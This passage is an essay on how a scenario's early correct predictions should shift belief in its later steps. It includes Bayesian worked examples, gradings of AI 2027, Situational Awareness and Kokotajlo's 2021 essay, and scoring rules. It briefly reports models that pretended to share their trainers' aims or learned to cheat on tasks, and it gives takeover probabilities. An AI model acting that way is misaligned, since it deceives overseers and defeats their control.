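Probability theory can combine all of this in one formula. Suppose a reader lists several worldviews that don't overlap and that between them cover every possibility. Then:

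P(late | early) = the sum, over all worldviews, of P(late | worldview) × P(worldview | early)

To estimate the chance of the late step, the reader takes its probability under each worldview, multiplies that by their credence in the worldview after the early predictions came true, and adds up the results. This assumes that, given a worldview, the early events provide no further evidence about the late ones.

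This example compares three worldviews about AI. In the self-accelerating one, AI that does AI research speeds up further progress. In the steady one, AI keeps improving at about its recent rate. In the stalling one, progress soon becomes very slow. The early hits are a scenario's opening predictions coming true roughly on time, and the late step is an intelligence explosion by a fixed date. The numbers below are made up.

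| Worldview | Starting credence | Chance of the early hits | Chance of the late step | Credence after the early hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-accelerating | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Steady | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Stalling | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Before any predictions come due, the chance of the late step is:

(0.2 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.05) + (0.3 × 0.01) = 0.148

Bayes' rule gives the last column. Multiplying each starting credence by the chance of the early hits gives 0.14, 0.30 and 0.06, and dividing each by their total, 0.50, gives the new credences. The chance of the late step is now:

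(0.28 × 0.6) + (0.60 × 0.05) + (0.12 × 0.01) = 0.199

The early hits raise the probability of the late step from about 15% to about 20%. Credence in the stalling worldview falls from 30% to 12%, but more of that lost credence goes to the steady worldview, which makes an explosion unlikely, than to the self-accelerating one.

Now suppose the reader makes another observation, such as a reliable measurement showing that AI had made AI research several times faster. Its chance is 0.5 under the self-accelerating worldview, 0.1 under the steady one and 0.02 under the stalling one, whether or not the early hits occurred. The same procedure moves the credences to about 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, and the probability of the late step rises from 20% to about 43%. This observation raises that probability far more than all the early hits did, because it is five times as likely under the self-accelerating worldview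 as under the steady one, while the early hits were only about 1.2 times as likely.

Changing one number at a time shows which ones affect the result most. If people with the stalling worldview had given the early hits a chance of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the hits would all but eliminate that worldview, but the probability of the late step would rise to only 22%. If people with the steady worldview had instead given the early hits a chance of 0.2, it would rise to 30%. Refuting people who expected AI to stall therefore does little to raise the probability of an intelligence explosion. The early hits raise it more if they surprised people who expected solid but unremarkable progress.

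The screening-off assumption is rarely exactly true of worldviews as broad as these. Lifland argues that it fails here because early coding automation makes a fast takeoff more likely, so an early hit is evidence about the speed of progress even for someone who already accepts that AI will accelerate its own development. A reader can allow for this by splitting the self-accelerating worldview into a fast and a slow version, each with half the credence. Suppose the early hits and the late step each have a 0.9 chance under the fast version, and chances of 0.5 and 0.3 under the slow one. The averages are the same as before, but the early hits now favour the fast version, and the probability of the late step rises to 22% instead of 20%. Lifland's point is correct with these numbers, but its effect is small. The effect would be larger if the two versions differed more in how likely they made the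 early hits.

### Why a count of hits can mislead

The calculation treated the early hits as one piece of evidence, but people who grade scenarios usually have a list of separate predictions. A longer list of correct predictions is not necessarily much stronger evidence.

Some of the events on such a list may have been under way when the author wrote the story. For example, *AI 2027* included data centres that were already under construction in early 2025, and people with all three worldviews would have expected companies to finish most of them. If an event has a 0.95 chance under every worldview, its arrival leaves the probability of the late step at exactly 15%. Other events are only partly under way, such as a test score that has been climbing for a year. If enough of the early chapters consisted of such events that even the stalling worldview gave the early hits a 0.5 chance, the probability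 of the late step would rise only to 17%.

Readers can also count this kind of evidence twice. Suppose someone studies progress up to April 2025 and settles on a starting credence of 0.2 for the self-accelerating worldview. That credence already takes the progress into account, so if the story's opening pages describe the same progress accurately, the reader has no reason to raise it. A grader can avoid both mistakes by asking what people with each worldview would have expected on the day of publication, given everything known by then.

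Many correct predictions can also be effects of one cause. Suppose companies find a much better way to train models to write code. Coding agents improve, scores rise on several tests of software engineering, revenue from coding tools grows and firms hire fewer junior programmers. Someone keeping score might count ten correct predictions. If they were independent within each worldview, and each had the chances in the table, the ratio of 0.7 to 0.6 would compound to nearly five, and the probability of the late step would rise to 41%. But if the first correct prediction made the other nine almost certain under every worldview, the probability of the late step would stay at about 20%.

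Real lists fall somewhere in between. Each new hit should be judged by how probable it was given both the worldview and the hits already counted. If better coding agents have already arrived, a rise in the eleventh coding score is unsurprising. The same correction protects forecasters from unfair criticism. If one chip shortage delays ten predicted events, that should count as much closer to one miss than to ten.

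The worldview may also leave the late step uncertain. Even if early hits made a reader certain of the self-accelerating worldview, the chance of the late step could not rise above 60%, which is its chance if that worldview is right. The limit is lower for the most dramatic parts of a story. Suppose that an intelligence explosion has a one-in-four chance of leading to AI takeover, whichever worldview is right. The chance of a takeover by this route then starts at 3.7%, rises to 5% after the early hits and to about 11% after the further observation, and can never exceed 15%.

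None of this evidence changes the one-in-four figure, because being right about how capable AI systems would become, as with the coding agents, is not evidence about what an AI would do with its power. A reader who wants to revise that part of the forecast needs evidence about the goals of AI systems and how well people can control them.

### Misses count by the same rule

If the early predictions had failed, the reader would have updated using the chances of failure under the three worldviews, which are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The probability of the self-accelerating worldview would have dropped to 12%, that of the stalling one would have risen to 48%, and that of the late step would have fallen from about 15% to about 10%. In this example, the late step's probability rises as much after success as it falls after failure, because the early predictions had an even chance of coming true.

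In general, a reader's starting credence must equal the average of the credences they might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So a reader who would become more confident if an early prediction came true must be ready to become less confident if it failed. If they are almost certain the prediction will come true, its success can raise their credence only slightly, but its failure may have to lower it a great deal.

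An event that happens late is a separate outcome from one that happens on time, with its own probability under each worldview. Suppose the early events arrive a year behind schedule, and that the chance of this was 0.2 under the self-accelerating worldview and 0.3 under each of the others. The probability of the later step, an explosion by the fixed date, then falls from 15% to about 12%. The delay is mild evidence against that step even though all the early events happened. With other probabilities it could be mild evidence in favour, so awarding half a point for a late event doesn't settle which way the delay counts.

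The estimate also changes if expected evidence fails to appear. After the early predictions came true, the reader gave the late step a 20% probability. If the further observation was due by a certain date and has not appeared by then, that probability falls to 14%, slightly lower than it was before any of the predictions came true.

This affects which predictions are worth watching, since an unlikely event can be more useful to follow than a likely one. After the early hits, the further observation has only about a 20% chance of occurring. If it occurs, the reader's credence in the late step rises by 23 percentage points, and if not, it falls by 6. The average change is about 9 points, compared with 5 for the early hits.

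The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to find such events by bringing together 22 forecasters and subject experts with opposing views of the danger from AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Together, the groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers could be expected to change their minds the most. Committing to these questions in advance also makes it harder for either side to decide afterwards that it had expected the result.

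A missed prediction can also look less damaging than it is. Crupi and Tentori (2010), in *Irrelevant Conjunction*, point out that the problem of irrelevant conjunction also arises when evidence counts against a hypothesis. They imagine a Dr. Cheap, who learns that the evidence counts against his hypothesis and responds by adding unrelated claims to it. On several standard measures, each addition makes the evidence look less damaging.

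Ben could do the same. If the month had passed without painters, Anna's credence in a sale would have fallen by 4.7 points, from 10% to 5.3%. Her credence in both a sale and rain on Christmas Day would have fallen by only 2.4 points, from 5% to 2.6%. If Ben had added a dozen more unrelated predictions, the drop would have been too small to notice.

Crupi and Tentori solve this by measuring a fall in probability as a share of the claim's initial probability. The sale and the combination then each lose 47%, so adding the rain doesn't reduce Ben's loss. They measure a rise as a share of the gap between the initial probability and certainty. When the painters do come, the sale's probability rises by 17% of that gap and the combination's by only 8%, so Ben gets no extra credit for adding the rain either.

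A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* starts with such a low probability that no failed prediction can lower it by many percentage points. That small drop is no comfort to its defenders, because if any step fails, the probability of the exact story falls to zero. The only question left is how much the failure also lowers the probability of the worldview behind the story.

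## What the scorecards of AI scenarios found

People have graded three AI scenarios in enough detail to show which predictions failed: Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *AI 2027*, and *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner thought that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that the US government would take over AI development. None of the three gave probabilities for its events, so graders had to decide what counted as a prediction and how close was close enough. Those decisions changed the scores a good deal.

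### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

In early 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong picked 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from *What 2026 looks like* and graded each one.

| Mark | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions marked | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column is the sum of the three years. The grader printed his or her own totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which with the 19 right make only 33.

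Kokotajlo was fully right on 78% of the predictions for 2022, 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. The grader expected this decline but was surprised that more than half were right overall, because Kokotajlo had offered the story as only one way things might go. The grader also rated how hard each prediction had been in 2021, and every prediction marked wrong had been at least somewhat speculative rather than something experts already agreed on.

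The marks are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who didn't check them all. Other people judged some of the same predictions differently. The grader thought the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models was one of the essay's most impressive hits. When Collier went through the essay with Kokotajlo in 2026, she listed it as a miss because some companies did train bigger models in 2024, and he agreed. The grader also thought the prediction that excitement about chatbots would fade in 2024 was one of the worst misses, but a commenter thought it was exactly right.

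Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed" on AI propaganda. In the essay, propaganda and automated censorship spread from 2024, and by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives use entirely separate technology. He had assumed that technology companies would keep moderating in favour of the left until conservatives left to build their own platforms. Instead, companies cut back on this moderation, and some began supporting Donald Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but many left-wing users stayed.

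He isn't sure how wrong he was about the propaganda, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He thinks it could be as widespread as he predicted or almost negligible. A grader can be more confident about the prediction of separate platforms, because a split that large would be easy to see.

Kokotajlo also expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. The LessWrong grader counted seven that opened between 2022 and 2024. Three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, but none could make the most advanced ones. The shortage got worse, especially for memory chips. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that capable agents would appear in 2025, though companies didn't train them on games as he expected. He underestimated how many people would use AI, predicting hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, when the real number is above a billion.

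From a quick look through the results, the LessWrong grader thought Kokotajlo's specific technical claims had done better than his claims about society.

### The February 2026 grading of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario on 12 February 2026. It said in a reply to a reader that it had counted nothing after the end of 2025.

For each numerical prediction, the team estimated a pace multiplier. Company valuations show roughly how this works. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April and reached $500 billion in October, so a rise that was predicted to take two or three months took about six. Lifland later put the valuation multiplier at 44%.

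| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% by mid-2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace |
| Research uplift | Growth from the team's estimate for early 2025 | Near that starting estimate at the end of 2025 |

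One possible exception in computing power was the size of training runs. The team's best guess was that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The team was extremely unsure of this because companies reveal so little about their training.

The slow progress on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing bugs in real software, surprised other forecasters too. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecasts for several other tests were close. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, the test of basic computer tasks, they expected 60% and the best score was 72.6%. They underestimated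 the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

In the LessWrong discussion of October 2025, one complaint was that nobody could compare *AI 2027* with rival forecasts of the same scores. The survey makes some of that comparison possible. On SWE-bench, *AI 2027* and the survey were both too optimistic. On OSWorld, the scenario's forecast of 65% by mid-2025 was closer to what happened than the survey's forecast of 60% by the end of the year. *AI 2027* therefore beat other forecasters on some measures, but the survey doesn't show that the scenario predicted the course of 2025 when they failed to.

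The team also went through the story's descriptions of 2025 sentence by sentence and judged most of them to be on schedule. As predicted, AI companies advertised agents as personal assistants but had trouble attracting many users. Coding agents became popular, as the story also predicted, though people didn't often give them instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. Some of the other matches were easy. For example, the story describes a company training a model to follow a written list of rules, which the team admitted was already happening when it published the story.

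Other matches depended on a generous reading. The team counted the story's claim that AI could help terrorists design biological weapons as on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both moved to stricter safety levels for biology. A reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for the stricter level. The team had treated the companies' precaution as a finding about what their models could do.

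The clearest qualitative miss was giving OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. The team put the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. Another reader pointed out that the public seemed to be getting the best coding agents about a month after the companies did, while the story had suggested a longer period of secret progress. The team agreed and said it had forgotten to mention this. Two months later, as FutureSearch noted, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 40 organisations, so a grader working in April would have graded the story more favourably on this point.

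### How the choice of method changed the score

The headline figure of 65% came from averaging the categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the type of average. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures were higher largely because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and averaging by category counted those seven together as one category.

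The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures because its main uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of computing power will produce, and counting data centres can't settle that. This reasoning is sensible, and it led the team to report the less flattering figures. But someone who thinks computing power is the main driver of AI progress could defend 84% on similar grounds.

For time horizons, the result depended on what counted as the original prediction. In April 2025, the team published a graph predicting growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, but the graph contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted. It was 1.04 times as fast as predicted by a typical path from the team's model at the time, among those in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027. The team thought its newer model would have given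 a figure between the two.

The first number is the right one for judging what the team told the public, but the second is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model, because a drawing mistake is weak evidence about the model's assumptions.

The SWE-bench result also depends on whether repeated attempts count. The team used Claude Opus 4.1's score of 74.5%, but *Checking in on AI-2027* reported 80% for the same model in August 2025. The higher scores in that post came from letting a model try each problem many times and submit the attempt that a second system rated best. By the team's figures, the best score rose 2.5 of the 13 points that *AI 2027* predicted, or about a fifth. If repeated attempts count, and the starting point is the comparable score of about 70%, it rose 10 of 15 points, or two-thirds.

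A commenter on the post objected to counting repeated attempts, partly because nobody knew how many the model had made or what they cost. Even if they did count, the commenter added, progress had been a third slower than predicted, at about 12 points in six months instead of 15 in five. The post had described the same result as one month late. Both descriptions are fair, but "a third slower" makes the forecast sound as if it will be years out by the end, rather than a near miss.

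They also disagreed about OSWorld, because its makers had replaced the original version with a corrected one. The commenter argued that the new version was easier, which would have put progress 46% behind. The author replied that one of OpenAI's agents had scored lower on the new version than on the old one, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

### What the 17% for research uplift means

Research uplift scored 17% in February, by far the lowest mark. Steve Newman, who pointed out the figure, took it to mean that uplift was only 17% of the predicted level, and Lifland corrected him. The figure is a pace multiplier, so it measures how far uplift had moved along the scenario's predicted path.

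The number is so low mainly because METR's trial of experienced programmers, published after *AI 2027*, led the team to lower its estimate of early-2025 uplift. But the team still used the old starting point to calculate the multiplier.

Some made-up numbers show the effect. Suppose the team originally thought uplift was 1.30 in April 2025 and predicted it would reach 1.50 by the end of the year. Suppose it now thinks uplift was 1.13 in April and reached 1.33. Uplift has risen by 0.20, as predicted. Measured from the old starting point of 1.30, however, it has risen by only 0.03, or 15% of the predicted amount.

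In his correction, Lifland wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean a multiplier of 0.83. This must be a slip, because the team had said that uplift at the end of 2025 was only about the level it had originally given for the start of the story.

So Newman was wrong about what the number measured, but right that uplift was well behind schedule. Kokotajlo argues that it was rising about as fast as expected. That is harder to check because it depends on estimates of uplift at the start and end of the year, and the team is unsure of both. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding uplift of 2, but METR's trial had shown that such impressions can be badly wrong. The team also thinks a coding uplift of 2 implies a much smaller uplift for AI research as a whole, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.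 In the story, research uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026.

### The August 2026 regrade

On 16 August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

Some of the increase reflected real change. In the spring, Lifland had said that AI company revenue was further ahead of the story than in February, and that valuations had risen from 44% of the predicted pace to roughly on trend. But the list of predictions had also changed. The team dropped the test scores for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly done well. It began to estimate uplift separately for publicly available AI and for the models companies use internally. It also left out the leading Chinese company's spending on computing power because it had too little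 data. The two headline figures alone don't show how much of the rise from 65% came from faster progress rather than the new list.

Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving in August 2026, since a test score from mid-2025 is of little use for that. It makes less sense for judging whether *AI 2027* was accurate, because old misses still count.

The team's biggest error was about public opinion. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would become more prominent among the issues Americans care about, but the survey the team had chosen as its measure showed no progress. AI seemed to team members to be a much bigger topic than a year before, so they wondered whether they had picked a bad measure. One reader replied that people who work on AI mostly hear from others interested in it, and that the survey was more trustworthy than the team's impressions. A team member agreed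 that readers with nothing else to go on should trust the survey more. The team also considered leaving public opinion out of the calculation, since AI doesn't improve any faster when more people talk about it.

Lifland and colleagues judged *AI 2027*'s early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but thought the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. In that chapter, China's government brings its AI companies' work together and makes getting computing power a priority. Lifland and colleagues aren't experts on China, but they thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. At 75% of the story's pace, this step would be due around December 2026, after which the slower pace would no longer explain its absence.

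Some smaller claims about China did better. In the story, Chinese AI is about six months behind the best American models. One index of test scores suggested a gap of about four months, though the team thought the real gap might be larger. The team also still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power, but wasn't sure.

The story was too optimistic about security. In it, OpenBrain can protect itself against major criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The team doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI deserved the same rating, because neither company was yet secure against its own AI agents. The team thought the companies might do better if the rating covered only theft of the models.

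### An independent tracker of 53 predictions

A consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the authors has also been tracking *AI 2027* and published these results about a year after it came out.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

AI agents collect the evidence, and the tracker's creator approves every change of status. By the creator's count, 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) were confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 27 of 31 (87%) without the 22 predictions that were still emerging or not yet testable.

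The tracker has no category for predictions that turned out to be false. Its worst grade is "behind", which implies that the event is still coming. This suits a scenario whose dates may slip, but even a prediction that can no longer come true can only be graded "behind".

The creator noticed that most predictions about AI's abilities were running late, while those about safety, security and government were often on time or early. The main example was Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown security flaws without help. The creator matched this to Agent-2, which arrives in early 2027 in the story. The other was the conflict between AI companies and the US Defense Department.

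This is close to the opposite of what the LessWrong grader found in the 2021 essay. But the first example is a success for technical forecasting, because finding security flaws is an ability, even if the tracker lists it under risk. The second example is political and matches the scenario only loosely. FutureSearch pointed out that in *AI 2027* the government considers using the Defense Production Act, which gives it power over private industry, to combine the country's AI resources. In reality, the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic remove safety restrictions from its models. A grader could count that as a hit for predicting the threat or a miss for getting its purpose wrong.

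### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Several graders have assessed Aschenbrenner's essay. An audit in June 2025 found that the essay's numbers on computing power, investment, chips and electricity were mostly accurate, although AI revenue was several months behind its forecast.

*How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude for most of the evaluation and Google's Gemini to look for mistakes. The clearest miss was again revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the highest figure in March was about $60 billion. A reader thought this wasn't bad with a few months still to go, and Harris softened the wording. Another reader pointed out that the central claim of Aschenbrenner's essay was about a US-China arms race. Harris agreed that the evaluation had given this too little attention and added a section on it.

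Using AI to grade predictions may introduce errors. The LessWrong user who graded Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also asked OpenAI's o3-mini to grade it. On a scale from 0 to 2, its marks differed from the user's by 0.75 on average. But o3-mini couldn't search the web, and the models available to Harris a year later were much better.

A forum post, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), sorted the essay's main claims into eight predictions. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source AI would fade away while American companies kept their best methods secret. The post put the best open models, which are Chinese, only three to six months behind the leading American ones. One reader thought this gap was still large enough to sustain an arms race. The author replied that a competitor who can download a nearly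 equal model a few months later is delayed but not shut out. The author said a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would change this verdict.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) separates the technical and industrial predictions from the political ones. The table shows some of each, with their status on 21 May 2026.

| Prediction | Status |
|---|---|
| Models will improve by thinking for longer before they answer | Several companies released models that do this |
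| AI will soon master GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test | The best score rose from 60% to 94.3% |
| Electricity will hold back American AI more than chips | Waiting times for large gas turbines reached six years |
| Leading AI companies will join a national project by 2027 or 2028 | No merger |
| Congress will spend trillions of dollars on it | No such spending |
| Democracies will form a coalition to develop AI | No coalition |
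| The United States will tighten its controls on chip exports | It loosened them |

Some of these verdicts may change. Aschenbrenner's deadline for the national project hasn't passed, so the eight-prediction scorecard left that prediction open. Dubach adds that a different administration could tighten export controls.

Still, the technical predictions had clearly done better than the political ones by the time Dubach graded them. Dubach's explanation is that Aschenbrenner predicted computing power and electricity use by extending trends that had been steady for years, while political outcomes depend on elections, changes of leadership and alliances, which have no comparable trends. A scenario can therefore be reliable about data centres but not about governments, even when the same person wrote both parts with equal confidence.

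Dubach also thinks the claim that aged worst was probably technical. Aschenbrenner was optimistic about alignment and argued that trained models usually end up doing what their developers meant. Researchers later found models that pretended to share their trainers' aims, and others that learned to cheat on harmless tasks and then behaved badly in other ways. Aschenbrenner had no trend line for how AI systems would behave as they grew more capable, so Dubach's explanation fits this failure too, even though this failure was not political.

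### Technical and political predictions

Across the three scenarios, technical predictions have mostly held up better than political and social ones. Kokotajlo predicted chatbots and agents but expected a split internet, and *AI 2027* was more accurate about coding than about China or public opinion. The evidence for this pattern is limited, because many of the political predictions aren't due yet and graders disagree about what counts as political. The pattern also has exceptions. *AI 2027* was far too optimistic about progress on SWE-bench, and Kokotajlo correctly predicted American restrictions on chip sales to China, although he expected them later than they came.

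Scorecards also tend to hide the difference. According to the eight-prediction scorecard, the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard leans towards numbers and away from strategic claims that may matter more. In February 2026, the team calculated the multiplier for *AI 2027* from numerical predictions alone and judged the rest only in words.

Suppose 32 of the 40 technical predictions in a scenario's early chapters come true, and 3 of the 10 political ones, for an overall score of 70%. If half of the later predictions are political, and each type comes true at the same rate as before, only 55% of the later predictions would be expected to come true. A single political event on which everything afterwards depends would have a 30% chance of happening.

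The later chapters of *AI 2027* contain many such events. China steals Agent-2, the US government tightens its hold on OpenBrain, and the two countries' AI systems negotiate a treaty. The technical steps also include claims about Agent-4's goals and whether its developers can detect them, which resemble Aschenbrenner's claims about alignment more than his forecasts of electricity use. The story's outcome depends on a committee vote of six to four, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a version of the story for each result.

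## How to score a story against probability forecasts

The people who graded AI scenarios had to make up their own marking schemes because the scenarios gave no probabilities for their events. When forecasters do state probabilities, graders can use standard formulas that score each forecast by how much probability it gave to what happened.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known formula in 1950. Let q be the probability a forecaster gives an event, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

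Brier score = (q − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Graders average the score over many questions.

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A perfect forecast again scores 0, but the score has no upper limit, so a confident mistake can raise it far more. The forecasting website Metaculus ranks AI models with a score based on this formula.

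Suppose Ben gives a 90% chance that painters will come next door in April, and Anna gives 60%.

| Forecast | Brier, if they come | Brier, if they don't | Logarithmic, if they come | Logarithmic, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Ben, 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Ben wins if the painters come and loses heavily if they don't. If the true chance is 70%, and the two make many forecasts like this, Anna's Brier scores will average 0.22 and Ben's 0.25. Someone who said 70% would average 0.21. In general, if the true chance is p, the average Brier score for saying q is:

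p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only (q − p)² depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true credence. Formulas with this property are called proper scoring rules, and the logarithmic score is another. The plain distance between q and o lacks this property. Under that formula, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect to score 0.42 by saying 70% and a better 0.30 by saying 100%, so it would reward exaggeration.

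Even a proper scoring rule needs many questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that each question shows only whether the event happened, not whether the probability was right. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. After 15 independent questions, the number of numerical predictions the AI Futures Project graded in February 2026, the worse forecaster would still have the better Brier score about 28% of the time. The expected gap between their scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 questions.

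### Reading a story as certain

*AI 2027* gives no probability q for its events. A grader could treat every sentence as a 100% forecast, but then the logarithmic score is infinite if even one sentence is false. The Brier score stays finite, but each true sentence scores 0 and each false one scores 1, so the average is just the share of sentences that were false.

A story with seven true sentences out of ten would score 0.30 if each sentence were graded as a forecast made with 100% confidence, a certainty the author never claimed. That is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. If the author had believed each sentence with 70% confidence and said so, the score would have been 0.21.

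If the grader assigns a lower probability afterwards, such as 70% for every prediction, the score depends on the grader's guess. This also doesn't help with events the author left out, because the grader can't tell whether the author thought they were impossible, or likely but not worth including.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer calls Brier scores inappropriate for texts like these, but thinks more subjective scores can still be informative. Graders have used several substitutes.

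### Hit rates

The simplest substitute is the share of predictions that came true. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous set. Of 69 predictions graded since 2018, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48%, or 57% if partial hits earn half a point. Partial credit matters more for the ten predictions made in 2025. Two were hits and five were partial hits, which gives 20% without partial credit and 45% with it.

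Forecasters can raise their hit rate by making safe predictions. The State of AI Report notes that most of its predictions concerned unlikely events, and that predicting nothing unusual would score well but tell readers nothing. A hit rate of 48% could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on how likely the predicted events were. Vague wording also raises the hit rate. Predictions Observatory's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* describes an attempt to check 65 expert predictions about AI and law in 2025. They broke down into 141 separate claims, and many were so vague that they could hardly fail. An author can also raise a hit rate by splitting one correct prediction into five.

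Scoring by strict deadlines also loses information. In 2018, the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

An author's hit rate on early steps is a guide to their hit rate on later steps only if the later steps are of the same kind and about as hard to predict. In *AI 2027*, most of the later steps are harder to predict.

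### Correctness times difficulty

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker interested in how far ahead people can predict, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by three science-fiction writers. Arb gave each prediction two scores.

| Mark | Correctness | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unambiguously wrong | Not used |
| 1 | Ambiguous, or a near miss | Already generally known |
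| 2 | Unambiguously right | Expert consensus |
| 3 | Not used | Speculative, but on trend |
| 4 | Not used | Above trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | Not used | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

Multiplying the marks gives a score from 0 to 10. A correct prediction gets 2 if everyone already knew it and 10 if nobody else saw it coming. This improves on the hit rate because it accounts for how surprising the event was.

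It can also encourage long shots, because a wrong prediction scores 0 however unlikely it was. A claim of difficulty 5 with a 25% chance of coming true has an expected score of 2.5, which is more than the 2 points for a certainty that everyone knows about. Difficulty is also hard to judge after the event, when the outcome may seem to have been obvious.

Whether a prediction came true can be just as disputable. In 1949, the novelist Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) presented Arb's results, and a reader objected to this prediction being marked incorrect. Heinlein was right within twelve years if one person in orbit counts as space travel, but wrong if he meant that ordinary people would buy tickets.

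The difficulty mark is a rough stand-in for the probability that other people would have given the event, but it averages over experts in general. To judge the later steps, a reader needs to know how surprising the event was to people who doubt those steps. They may have found it easy to predict even if most experts did not.

### Pace multipliers

The pace multiplier gives an author credit for getting the speed of change right. It suits a story whose events happen in the right order but on the wrong dates. The grading of *AI 2027* showed that the multiplier depends heavily on which quantities the grader includes, where each one starts and how they are averaged.

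The multiplier has two further weaknesses as a measure of accuracy. When the predicted change is small, a small measurement error can change the multiplier a lot. *AI 2027* predicted a rise of 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, so a one-point error changes the multiplier by 0.08. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out when multipliers are averaged. If revenue grows at 1.5 times the predicted pace and valuations at 0.5 times, the average is 1, although both predictions were badly wrong. A multiplier can help to redate the later steps, but redating them assumes that they will happen.

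### Likelihood ratios against a rival forecast

A grader can also compare the author with someone who forecast the same event at the same time. If Ben said 90%, Anna said 60% and the painters came, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 in Ben's favour. The gap between their logarithmic scores, 0.51 and 0.11, is the logarithm of 1.5, apart from rounding. Adding up logarithmic scores over many questions is therefore equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios, as long as each forecaster's later probabilities take the earlier results into account.

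Unlike the other methods, this one gives a reader the number by which to multiply the odds between two views. The result can be evidence about the later steps if the two forecasters disagree about those steps because their worldviews differ. But a defender can make the scenario look good by picking a weak rival, and either side can reconstruct convenient probabilities after the results are known.

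### One prediction graded four ways

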